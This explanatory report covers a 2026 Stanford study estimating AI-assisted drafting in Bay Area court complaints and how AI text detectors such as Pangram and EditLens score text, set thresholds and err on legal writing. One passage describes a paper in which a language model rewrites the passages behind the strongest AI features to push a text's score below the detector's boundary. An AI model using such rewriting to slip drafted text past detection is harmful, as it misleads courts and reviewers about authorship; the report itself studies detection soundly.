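# How a 2026 Stanford study detected AI-drafted text in Bay Area court complaints

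## What the study measured and why it was needed

*Detection Objection* is a 2026 study of how often people use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help write complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits in American state courts. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) carried out the study, which HAI announced on November 19, 2026. The main result is that almost none of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County showed signs of AI-assisted drafting in 2022, but more than a third did by 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. One co-author is Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor (Focal News, *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged*, 2026) and RegLab's faculty director (The Verge, *All rise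 for JudgeGPT*, 2026).

Published accounts differ on what the figure covers. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) applies the same "more than a third" to all civil lawsuits filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, except those over debt collection, which adds a second county and leaves out one type of case. It also refers to lawsuits filed, while HAI refers to complaints examined, and the share would hold for all lawsuits filed only if the complaints examined were representative. A more cautious reading is that more than a third of the 2026 complaints the researchers examined in the two counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI-assisted drafting. Debt collection cases are common in civil courts, so the share among all civil complaints could be quite different. The study covers four state courts, and the headline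 figure is for the Bay Area.

AI-assisted text means text that a language model wrote or edited, in whole or in part. This includes both a complaint that a chatbot composed from a few lines of notes and one that a lawyer wrote and then had a chatbot polish. The study reports signs of such text because the researchers compared wording and did not observe anyone drafting. Their method, ScoreMix, estimates the share of filings that look more like filings known to contain AI-invented material than like filings from before ChatGPT. This share does not measure the quality of the filings. Riana Pfefferkorn, an HAI policy fellow who took no part in the study, told Focal News that the mere use of AI in drafting a document implies nothing about how good the document is.

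### Complaints and the courts that receive them

A plaintiff opens a civil lawsuit by filing a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's account of the facts, the legal claims and what the plaintiff wants. The study's headline figure does not cover the defendant's answer, the motions or the briefs, which come later.

Most American lawsuits begin in state trial courts. KQED reports that these courts handle nearly all of the country's cases. Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* describes the largest of them, the Los Angeles Superior Court, which hears civil, criminal, family and juvenile matters for a county of about 10 million people. This report concerns only civil cases.

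Many people in these courts have no lawyer and are known as self-represented, or pro se, litigants. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) reports that 75% of the 20 million civil cases Americans file each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Self-represented litigants are much less common in federal courts. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that their share of filings, excluding prisoners' cases, was about 11% for most of the period studied and 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

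The 75% does not apply to complaints because it includes defendants, and in evictions, debt collection and foreclosures many defendants never appear or write anything. Among self-represented litigants, only those who sue affect the Stanford figure, and the researchers found the steepest rise in AI-assisted text in that group.

Ho told Focal News that many self-represented litigants now use generative AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library, and that it could improve their complaints. Stanford HAI warns that a wave of AI-generated cases could also overwhelm the courts and delay justice for vulnerable people. The weight each possibility deserves depends partly on how common AI drafting is, which nobody had measured in state trial courts until recently.

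The number of lawsuits is not a reliable measure of AI use, because either can rise without the other. Civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, according to National Center for State Courts data in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. These totals are lower than HAI's 20 million, presumably because the two counts define a civil case differently. Contract disputes drove the increase while tort and real estate cases did not rise, which made generative AI one possible explanation. But Diane Robinson, a researcher at the Center, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is leading to more cases.

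### What a count of fake citations leaves out

The best-known evidence of AI in the courts is the hallucinated citation, a language model's reference to a case or passage that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of court decisions that deal with such material. The tally included more than 1,200 decisions in April 2026, about 800 of them from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). ComplexDiscovery reported that a public database of this kind had reached 2,022 decisions by September 7.

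Although those numbers are large for a type of professional embarrassment, they are tiny for a court system. All 800 American cases amount to fewer than one for every 15,000 of the 12.5 million state civil cases in a single year. Even that ratio overstates their share, because the 800 accumulated over several years and include federal cases. No one could use these counts to reach an estimate of a third or to rule one out.

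The gap arises because a use of AI enters the tally only if the model invents something, the person filing misses it, someone else notices, and a court addresses the matter in a decision. A lawyer who drafts with a chatbot and checks every reference is not counted, and neither is a self-represented litigant whose AI-written complaint cites no cases. The second situation must be common, since a complaint mainly sets out facts and claims and usually leaves the argument from precedent to later briefs. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations or of AI use in filings.

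Whether anyone notices the errors also depends on chance. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out fake cases and judges sometimes find them, but that AI errors have tripped up judges too. If the defendant never appears, there is no opposing lawyer to check. Some errors are also harder to find. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup will expose a case that does not exist, or a citation that leads to a different case from the one named. Someone has to read the court's opinion to catch a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real case cited for something it does not hold.

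Changes in the tally are also a poor guide to changes in AI use. The tally will rise if judges check more carefully and may fall if newer models invent fewer cases, regardless of how the amount of AI drafting changes.

A citation to an invented case is nearly conclusive evidence that someone used a language model to prepare the filing. The Stanford researchers therefore used filings with such citations as known examples of AI use, in a test set they call PhantomDocket, and looked for another way to measure AI use in other filings.

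### Detectors and their errors

That other way is the AI detector, software that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote or edited a text. A detector does not depend on anyone making a mistake, so researchers can run it over every complaint in a collection. It gives each text a detector score, which is higher when the text looks more like AI writing. To turn the score into a yes or no, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text is labeled "AI-written".

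Two numbers describe how well the labels work. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI-written. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that it labels correctly. A lower threshold catches more AI writing but also wrongly flags more human writing. In the study, a single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

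The researchers wanted to know the prevalence, which is the share of all filings in a group that contain AI-assisted text. This is easily confused with the share that a detector flags. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 complaints contain AI-assisted text, so the prevalence is 30%. The detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 240 of the 300 AI-assisted complaints and 35 of the 700 human-written ones, 275 in all. The flagged share is 27.5%, which is close to the prevalence only because the 60 misses and 35 false alarms partly cancel out.

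If the same detector, with the same threshold, is run on 1,000 complaints from an earlier year in which only 20 contain AI-assisted text, it flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. The flagged share is 6.5%, more than three times the true prevalence of 2%. Three out of four flags are wrong, compared with about one in eight in the later year, because AI-assisted text was rarer in the earlier year and false alarms therefore made up more of the flags.

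A researcher who knows a detector's two error rates can estimate prevalence from the share of texts it flags. Finding those rates requires calibration, which means adjusting the detector's output against texts of known origin. Error rates for one kind of writing may not hold for another, and one rate can be much higher than the other. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%, but missed 26.5% of the AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. Counting Pangram's flags in these fields would therefore produce almost no false accusations but far too low an estimate of prevalence.

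Legal complaints differ from scientific abstracts and pose their own problems for AI detectors. Before the Stanford study, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* had already criticised an earlier study of the federal courts for relying on detectors, which it said offer "a limited signal, not a verdict". It argued that the detectors' weaknesses were particularly important because the federal study's first recommendation was to repeat the exercise on state court data.

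### The share of filings and the single filing

Estimating what share of a group of filings contains AI-assisted text is different from determining whether a language model helped write a particular filing, and people easily confuse the two. The same scores may serve as evidence on both questions, but they are much stronger evidence about the share.

In the invented example, a researcher who knows the two error rates can recover the 30% from the 275 flags, but can't tell which 35 of them are false alarms. The estimate still works because the number of errors across 1,000 complaints is roughly predictable, so the researcher can correct for it. Correcting the total doesn't clear the 35 people who wrote their own complaints and were wrongly flagged.

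*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) distinguishes detectors that classify a single passage from research that estimates AI use across a whole body of text. It cites a 2024 study of peer reviews at AI conferences, which estimated that a language model had probably modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text. Such an estimate describes the reviews as a whole and doesn't identify individual reviewers who used AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies the same reasoning to web pages, treating a detector score as a noisy measurement of something nobody can observe directly, rather than as a label.

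Whether a particular filing was drafted with AI can have financial consequences in court. OPB reports on an Oregon lawyer whose AI-generated errors led a federal court to impose $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Such errors can be checked against the record, whereas a detector score is only a judgement that the wording resembles other wording.

If the assumed error rate is wrong, the estimated share will be wrong too, and a larger sample will only make it look more precise. Suppose the detector in the example mislabelled 15% of human-written complaints, because it classed lawyers' stock phrases as machine-written, while the researcher assumed 5%. The 700 human-written complaints would produce 105 false alarms instead of 35, and the researcher would count the extra 70 as AI use.

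## How AI detectors read a text, and why legal writing gives them trouble

Pangram and EditLens, the two detectors named in the Stanford study, are language models. Their developers took a model already trained on written language and trained it further on texts of known origin until it could tell human writing from machine writing. A detector's error rates depend on those texts. Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram and helped create EditLens, does not list court filings among the training texts.

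### How developers train a detector

Training a detector starts with texts that people certainly wrote. The simplest way to be sure is to use texts from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. For each human text, the developers have a language model write a counterpart of the same kind on the same subject, which Pangram Labs calls a synthetic mirror. Without this pairing, if all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI examples were school essays, a detector could score perfectly by telling reviews from essays. Pairing each review with an AI review leaves only the manner of writing to distinguish them.

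According to Pangram Labs, an early version of its detector split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turned each token into a list of numbers that represented its meaning. A neural network combined these lists into one for the whole passage, and its final layer converted that into a prediction, where 0 meant human and 1 meant AI. The training procedure went through many thousands of examples, adjusting the network slightly to reduce the error whenever a prediction was wrong.

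A detector trained in this way still raises too many false alarms for most uses. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) addressed this with hard negative mining. The developers run the detector over a large stock of human writing, pick out the texts it wrongly labels as AI-written, generate mirrors for those texts and train on the new pairs. Emi and Spero report that this cut the false positive rate by orders of magnitude for kinds of writing with plentiful data, such as reviews. The technique works only where developers have a large stock of human writing to search, and a detector has not been corrected for complaints if its developers never searched them for false alarms.

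A network can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Pangram divides a long document into segments. It scores each segment before producing an overall score and a label, as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains. The verdict can depend on how the segment results are combined. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI-generated ideas in long texts, uses a rule from Pangram 4's documentation that counts a text as AI when the fraction judged AI-written plus half the fraction judged AI-assisted is at least 0.5. If Pangram judged 30% of a complaint AI-written, 20% AI-assisted and 50% human, the total would be 0.4. The complaint would count as human even though half of it was judged AI-written or AI-assisted, but it would count as AI if the threshold were 0.4 or lower.

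### Visible markers and hidden features

Most people who try to spot AI writing by eye look for markers such as frequent em dashes. Researchers can count such markers. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27.1 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 20.6 times as often and "additionally" 6.1 times as often. *The New Pro Se*, a study of federal complaints, built an index from variation in sentence length, use of words typical of AI, and variety of vocabulary.

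Markers are easy to explain but also easy to remove, and their meaning depends on the kind of writing. "Consequently" may be a sign of AI in a restaurant review but ordinary in a lawyer's account of damages. Stanford HAI uses em dashes as a general example, noting that signs of AI may show up differently where people use language differently. It describes the filings with hallucinated citations as "rife with novel telltale signs" but doesn't list those signs, and it doesn't report finding em dashes as a marker in court filings.

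A trained detector works from the full wording and needs no list of markers. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* notes that its own 14 numerical measures of style do not capture overused transition words, whereas EditLens has access to them through the raw text. This difference matters most when a person wrote the first draft because, according to the paper, language models leave a consistent trace when they write a text but not when they edit one. A fixed list of markers is therefore a poor tool for finding a complaint that a chatbot only polished.

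A score alone doesn't show why a detector reached it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes detectors intended to explain their scores. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity inside a neural network into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Each active feature raises or lowers the score. The document's score is the sum of these contributions plus a fixed constant, and the detector labels the document "AI" if the score is above a set boundary.

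In an invented example, the boundary is 0 and the constant is −0.5. Evenly built sentences in a complaint contribute +1.2, a run of abstract nouns contributes +0.6, and an oddly specific account of a broken stair contributes −1.0. The score is 0.3, which is above the boundary, so the label is "AI". If the writer rephrased one passage to remove the abstract nouns, the score would fall to −0.3 and the label would change, although most of the complaint would be the same.

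The paper uses this structure to have a language model rewrite the passages behind the strongest AI features, with the aim of bringing the score below the boundary while changing as few words as possible. According to the instructions, a good edit typically changes well under 20% of the words. Such a detector therefore weighs evidence for and against AI drafting, and a few passages can change the result. A lawyer could dispute each item on the list, which wouldn't be possible if the detector gave only a single number.

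### Pangram

Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded Pangram Labs, which has released several generations of the detector. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the January 2026 version. The company trained it mainly on long-form prose: essays, creative writing, reviews, books, Wikipedia articles, news, scientific papers and general web text. It generated the AI examples itself. Pangram 3.1 needs at least 75 words, and for each segment it returns a score from 0 to 1, a level of confidence, and one of four labels: human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. Light assistance covers corrected spelling, updated phrasing and translation. Moderate assistance means a model rewrote significant portions or added its own content.

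The score measures how much AI was involved in writing a text. According to Pangram Labs (2026), in version 3.3, released in May 2026, a score up to 0.25 means human writing, a score of 0.75 or more means AI writing, and scores in between fall into two grades of AI assistance. A score of 0.4 therefore means light assistance, though it is easy to misread as a 40% chance that AI was used.

The developers also weighted the detector's training and adjusted its output so that a false positive would be five times less likely than a miss. That is sensible for a product that teachers use to check students' essays, but it makes a raw count of flags more likely to understate how common AI-drafted text is.

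Pangram 4 followed in July 2026 and is six times larger than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI texts. The company measured the first figure on a million samples of English web text and the second on about 520,000 AI texts from 26 models, according to *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026). Kharisma writes for eesel, which sells an AI blog writer and runs its own drafts through Pangram.

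Tests by other researchers support the low false positive rate on everyday prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used older web pages as a control, assuming people had written them. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593, nearly 8%. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested the slightly newer Pangram 4.1, which flagged none of the fully human documents and detected 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones.

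Good detectors can disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers* took 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human, and ran them through GPTZero, a competing detector. GPTZero agreed with 490 of the human labels but only 392 of the AI labels. The comparison can't show which detector was right, because nobody knew for certain who or what had written each article.

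### EditLens

Much AI writing starts with a person's own words. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied. When a chatbot rephrases every sentence of somebody's account, the result can't be separated into human and machine parts. The team, from Pangram Labs, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Maryland, therefore trained the EditLens detector to estimate how much a model had changed a text.

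The team collected human texts from before 2022: product and business reviews, short stories from Reddit, educational web articles and news. Three language models wrote matching texts and also edited the originals. The team assembled 303 editing instructions, ranging from "Fix any grammatical mistakes in this text" to requests for a complete rewrite, and set some aside for testing.

The training also needed a number for the extent of each edit. The team turned the original and the edited version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the cosine distance between the lists, which is 0 for identical texts and grows as they diverge. They treated a distance of 0.03 or less as no AI editing and 0.15 or more as fully AI-written. In between, the target score rises in a straight line:

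target score = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

An edit with a distance of 0.09, for example, gets a target score of 0.5. The team also tried a second measure, the share of phrases in the edited version that closely match a phrase in the original. To check both measures against human judgement, they asked three people who read a lot of AI text to compare pairs of edits. Both measures matched the readers' judgements moderately well.

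During training, EditLens receives only the edited version of a text and must predict the target score. Researchers can therefore use it to grade a finished complaint without having the first draft.

In tests, EditLens scores rose with the amount of editing. Among texts edited with the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and requests to summarise or add detail produced the highest. A single AI edit raised the average score of human texts by 0.38 but barely changed the average for AI-written texts, which suggests that EditLens responds to AI involvement, not just to revision. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. A litigant who asks a chatbot only to correct spelling would probably get a low score, and one who asks it to expand a page of notes a high one.

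EditLens performed worse on unfamiliar material. The team kept emails from the energy company Enron out of the training data. On these emails, the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect sorting, fell from 0.904 to 0.866. On texts from a language model that was not used in training, it fell to 0.850. Both drops are modest, but a complaint is much less like a news article or a review than an office email is, so the score could fall further on complaints.

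Unlike Pangram, EditLens is open to outside researchers. Pangram Labs' *Introducing Open Pangram* describes two released versions, one with 3 billion parameters that reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time and one with 355 million that reads up to 512. Anyone can run them and choose the thresholds. For the larger version, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* counts scores below 0.16 as human and scores above 0.63 as AI-generated. These cut-offs differ from Pangram 3.3's, so the same score does not mean the same thing in both detectors.

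### What a complaint gives a detector to work with

Stanford HAI gives three reasons why legal writing is difficult for detectors. Its vocabulary is narrower than that of general language, it repeats standard passages known as boilerplate, and the training data of commercial detectors may not have included legal writing. The following invented passage shows the first two:

> 14. Plaintiff repeats and realleges each allegation in paragraphs 1 through 13 as though fully set forth herein.
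>
> 15. Plaintiff is informed and believes, and on that basis alleges, that Defendant owed Plaintiff a duty of reasonable care.
>
> 16. Defendant breached that duty. As a direct and proximate result, Plaintiff suffered damages in an amount to be proven at trial.

The standard paragraphs in a complaint don't show who or what wrote them. A lawyer would copy them from an earlier complaint, a self-represented litigant might find them in a book of forms, and a chatbot would produce much the same words because its training text contained so many examples. A detector compares how people and machines choose their words, and these paragraphs involve hardly any choice. The useful evidence is in the part the writer had to compose, mainly the account of what happened, which may be only a few paragraphs in a short complaint.

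Boilerplate can lead a detector to flag or pass a passage regardless of who wrote it. The detector may flag the passage if it has learned to associate even, predictable sentences with machines, or pass it if its training data contained such phrases only in old human documents. The resulting errors are not independent, because a detector that misclassifies one stock paragraph may misclassify it in every complaint that contains it, and a single law firm can file hundreds of those.

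In Pangram's own documentation, Emi and colleagues warn that templated writing, bullet-point lists and reference sections are more likely than other text to produce false positives. Kharisma quotes the documentation for Pangram 4, which lists templated writing among the material that is outside the detector's main scope or more prone to errors. Neither warning mentions complaints, but complaints are largely templated and set out in numbered paragraphs.

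The third reason is harder to confirm, which is presumably why HAI says only that the training data "may not" have included legal writing. The training categories for Pangram 3.1 and EditLens don't include legal writing, but both include web articles or general web text. A large sample of the web probably contains some court opinions and legal forms, but few complaints by people without lawyers. The company's test results for Pangram 3.1 have no legal category either, and the false positive rate varied widely by kind of writing, from 0.01% for English academic writing to 0.05% for biomedical papers and 0.52% for poetry.

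Detectors may also have trouble with complaints written by self-represented litigants. Georgetown Law points to research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English speakers as AI-generated, and many of these speakers go to court without a lawyer. Newer detectors may have largely fixed this. Emi and colleagues report that Pangram 3.1 produced no false positives on 91 texts by non-native writers, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 2% or 3%, and it included no complaints.

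HAI reports that Pangram and EditLens either failed to detect AI automatically or needed extensive tuning in the Stanford researchers' tests. The researchers found detection rates "especially poor in professional domains". These results are the most direct evidence that detectors perform poorly on legal text. KQED reports that the researchers expect detection to become even harder as developers train language models to mimic human style.

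### Evidence from mathematics and science

Detectors can also miss most AI-written text in mathematics, another specialised field. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on human and AI-written mathematical text, generally comparing them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Going by its own labels, Pangram 4 caught only 32.4% of the AI-written proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. EditLens caught 24.5% of the AI-written prose passages and did badly on proofs. Pangram 4's maker reports a detection rate above 99% on its general test set.

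The AI passages in the proofs were detectable despite the low figures. Detectors that the *SnapJudge* team trained for this material caught roughly 88% to 92% of them from extracted text, and 92% to 96% from the LaTeX source, the code in which mathematicians write their papers. Most of the gap between these detectors and Pangram seems to come from Pangram's unfamiliarity with the material, and only a few points from the formatting lost in extraction. These figures, including the 32.4%, are not evidence about court filings, because proofs are mostly symbols, while complaints are mostly ordinary words in fixed phrases.

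Detection losses were smaller but still substantial for scientific prose, which is closer to legal writing because it consists of sentences. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, cited above for its social and health science figures, also found that Pangram 3.3.2 missed 31.4% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the physical sciences and 33.4% in the life sciences. An abstract counted as missed only if Pangram called it fully human-written, so these rates are generous to the detector. The miss rate also depended strongly on which language model rewrote the abstract.

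Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same version on AI text that imitated the style of named authors. According to Kharisma, Pangram missed 10% of the AI text overall and 25% of the AI-written scientific text, but flagged none of 495 human passages. In both studies of scientific prose, the detector's errors were mainly missed AI text. The balance may be different for complaints, because the company warns that templated writing attracts false positives. Only a test on filings of known origin can show whether it is.

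### Text extracted from PDFs

A detector usually needs another program to extract a complaint's text from its file. Courts generally keep filings as PDFs, and some of those are scanned images of paper pages. Extracting text from a scan requires optical character recognition (OCR), which guesses each letter from its shape. *SnapJudge* describes how OCR can insert symbols that language models commonly use into human-written text, making it look more like AI writing. Researchers then have to raise the detection threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, so the detector catches less AI text.

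The study measured this on mathematics, which has many symbols to get wrong, so complaints might suffer less. But typed pleadings in California have line numbers down the left margin, and careless extraction can drop those numbers into the middle of sentences. Court stamps, captions and page footers can also end up in the text. Emi and colleagues advise users to remove headers and footers before a check, and to submit plain text or Word files where possible because the program that reads PDFs can make errors. Researchers who work from court records seldom have the Word file, so extraction errors can also change a complaint's score, regardless of who wrote it.

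## How detector settings moved the estimate from 10% to 98%

The Stanford researchers ran one AI detector on the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County under different settings, and it flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of them as AI-written. Stanford HAI calls this a cautionary tale for AI detection in specialised fields. Its announcement does not name the detector or give the settings behind either figure or the share flagged under the default settings, so it is unclear what result an ordinary user would have got.

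The complaints were the same at each setting, so 10% and 98% can't both be close to the true share containing AI-assisted text. Suppose the true share was 35%, consistent with the study's own estimate of more than a third. Then a setting that flags 98 of every 100 complaints must wrongly flag at least 63 of the 65 human-written ones, and a setting that flags only 10 must miss at least 25 of the 35 AI-assisted ones.

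### The threshold

Moving the threshold relabels only the texts whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. If the Stanford researchers varied only the threshold, 88% of the complaints scored between the lowest and highest thresholds they tried.

Some detectors are very sensitive to the choice of threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists false positive rates for eight detectors on RAID, a public collection of human and AI texts for testing detectors. One of them, GLTR, wrongly flagged every human text at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.3% of them at 0.5. Its rate fell to 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Another detector, Binoculars, never exceeded 0.07% at any of the four thresholds. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore not a neutral setting, because its effect depends on the detector.

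On ordinary prose, Pangram's results depend much less on the threshold because its scores cluster at the two ends of the scale. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports Pangram scores for 330 pieces of writing. Most human pieces scored 0 and most AI pieces scored 1. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 to avoid flagging the few human pieces that scored above 0, but a much lower threshold would have given similar results. If Pangram produced the Stanford range, then either complaints get far more scores near the middle than ordinary prose does, or the Stanford researchers varied something besides the threshold.

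A detector can give similar results at different thresholds and still perform poorly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested several thresholds on scientific abstracts from 2023 to 2025. At every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, Pangram flagged about 15% of the original abstracts and about 80% of those that a language model had lightly edited. Some of the original authors may have used AI themselves, so the 15% is not a true false positive rate. GPTZero, another detector, flagged about half of the light edits at 0.5 and missed 38% of all the AI-rewritten abstracts. No threshold for either detector kept flags on originals, flags on light edits and missed AI text all low.

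Researchers can replace a detector maker's threshold with their own by scoring human-written texts of the kind they want to study and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share of those texts exceeds it. *SnapJudge* did this for mathematical writing, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. The new threshold raised Pangram 4's detection rate on AI-written proofs in extracted text from 32.4% to 65.6%. On the prose in mathematical papers, the rate rose from 69.4% to 87.1%. The detector and the passages were the same in both tests, so the maker's threshold had been too strict for this material. It could be too strict or too lenient for court complaints.

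Setting a threshold this way takes a lot of human writing. Pangram's fees limited the *SnapJudge* team to 3,000 human-written passages. With that many, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% meant allowing three false alarms, so a few unusual passages could have moved the threshold. The team used about 350,000 human-written passages for the detectors it trained itself.

### What counts as AI

Many detectors have a middle label, such as "mixed" or "AI-assisted", for texts that are partly or lightly AI-written. A researcher who wants a single percentage has to decide whether to count those texts as AI-written or human-written.

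*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) compared detector settings on application essays written before ChatGPT's release, so any flag was almost certainly a mistake. Pangram and GPTZero both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" counted too. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and included low-confidence labels.

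Other researchers have made this decision in different ways:

- *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* used an older version of Pangram with seven labels and merged them into human, mixed and AI. "Likely AI" went into the mixed group. When the team compared Pangram with GPTZero, however, it counted GPTZero's "mixed" as AI.
- The *IdeaLens* team gives AI-assisted passages half weight, following the Pangram 4 rule described earlier.
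- The *SnapJudge* team counted both "AI" and "mixed" as AI when it used Pangram's own labels. In the online demonstration of its own detectors, however, it groups AI-polished text with human writing, because those detectors rarely chose the polished label for real papers.

How much this choice changes a prevalence estimate depends on how many texts are AI-polished. In recent scientific papers, *SnapJudge*'s detectors classed at most 1.1% of passages in any month as AI-polished and up to 31.1% as AI-generated, so the choice would hardly change the estimate there. It could change the estimate for complaints a great deal if many lawyers write their own drafts and then have a chatbot tidy them.

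Even a half-weight rule can flag light editing. *IdeaLens* applied it to essays that people wrote and a language model then revised. Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of the essays after minor corrections and 94.3% after a rewrite that kept the original content. Those flags are correct under the Stanford study's broad definition of AI-assisted text, but someone who wanted to count only complaints that a chatbot composed would consider most of them false alarms.

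### Combining segments and choosing the text

A detector that scores a long complaint in segments also needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict. *SnapJudge*'s text detector averages the scores over overlapping windows of 512 tokens. A short AI-written passage barely changes the average for a long human-written document. A rule that flags the whole document if any segment looks AI-written would catch that passage, but each segment adds another chance of a false flag. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human segments, and its errors were independent, a human-written complaint of 20 segments would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

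A single overall score also doesn't show how the AI was used. *MixDetect* (2026) describes the amount of AI editing in a text as scope (how much of the text the AI changed) multiplied by intensity (how heavily the AI changed it). Suppose a chatbot rewrites 25% of one complaint heavily, at an intensity of 0.8, and 80% of another lightly, at 0.25. The overall score is 0.2 for both, so any threshold on that score treats the complaints alike. The overall score in *MixDetect* closely tracks the EditLens score, which suggests that EditLens would also have trouble telling the two complaints apart.

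The result can also depend on how much of a document the researcher submits. Pangram charges by the word, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* submitted no more than 750 words of each web page to it. The larger open version of EditLens processes roughly the same amount at a time. The first 750 words of a complaint usually identify the parties and explain why the case belongs in that court, mostly in standard wording, and may end before the plaintiff's account of events begins. Submitting only that account would avoid the boilerplate but could leave too little text, and *SnapJudge* found Pangram 4 especially weak on short passages.

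### One complaint under several rules

An invented 3,000-word complaint shows how these choices interact. The detector classes the first 750 words as human, the next 1,200 (the plaintiff's story) as AI-assisted, the next 750 (the legal claims) as AI-written, and the last 300 as human. That makes the complaint 25% AI-written, 40% AI-assisted and 35% human. Suppose the detector also labels the whole complaint "mixed" and gives it an overall score of 0.45.

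| Rule | Result for this complaint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the label "AI" | The label is "mixed" | Human |
| Count "AI" and "mixed", as in *SnapJudge* | The label is "mixed" | AI |
| AI fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction must reach 0.5, as in *IdeaLens* | 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 | Human |
| The *IdeaLens* rule on the first 750 words only | 0 + 0 = 0 | Human |
| The *IdeaLens* rule on the story and legal claims only | 0.38 + 0.31 = 0.69 | AI |
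| Threshold reset to a 0.1% false positive rate, where human complaints score low | 0.45 is above a threshold of 0.30 | AI |
| Threshold reset to a 0.1% false positive rate, where human complaints score high | 0.45 is below a threshold of 0.60 | Human |

Researchers could defend any of these rules, and none of them changes the detector. The last two rows differ only in which human-written complaints the researcher used to set the threshold, so whether this complaint is flagged depends on how other people's filings scored. If 300 of the 1,000 complaints in a collection resembled this one, switching from the *IdeaLens* rule to the *SnapJudge* labels would raise the flagged share by 30 percentage points.

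### Published error rates

Glickenhaus and colleagues at Pangram Labs report a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34% for Pangram 4. Thai and colleagues report an F1 score for EditLens of 94.7% when it sorts texts into two classes and 90.4% when it sorts them into three. These combined scores aren't directly comparable with Pangram's two rates.

Other teams have published the following results. None of the texts were court filings.

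| Detector | Source | Texts | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | *IdeaLens* | 19 test sets of fully human and fully AI documents | 0.3% | 97.3% |
| Pangram 4 | *IdeaLens* | 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT | 0% | not tested |
| Pangram 4 | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 older web pages | 0.01% | not tested |
| Pangram 4.1 | *Frontier models need only one text* | Fully human and fully AI documents | 0.00% | 96.7% |
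| EditLens, larger version | *IdeaLens* | The same 19 test sets | 0.2% | 81.8% |

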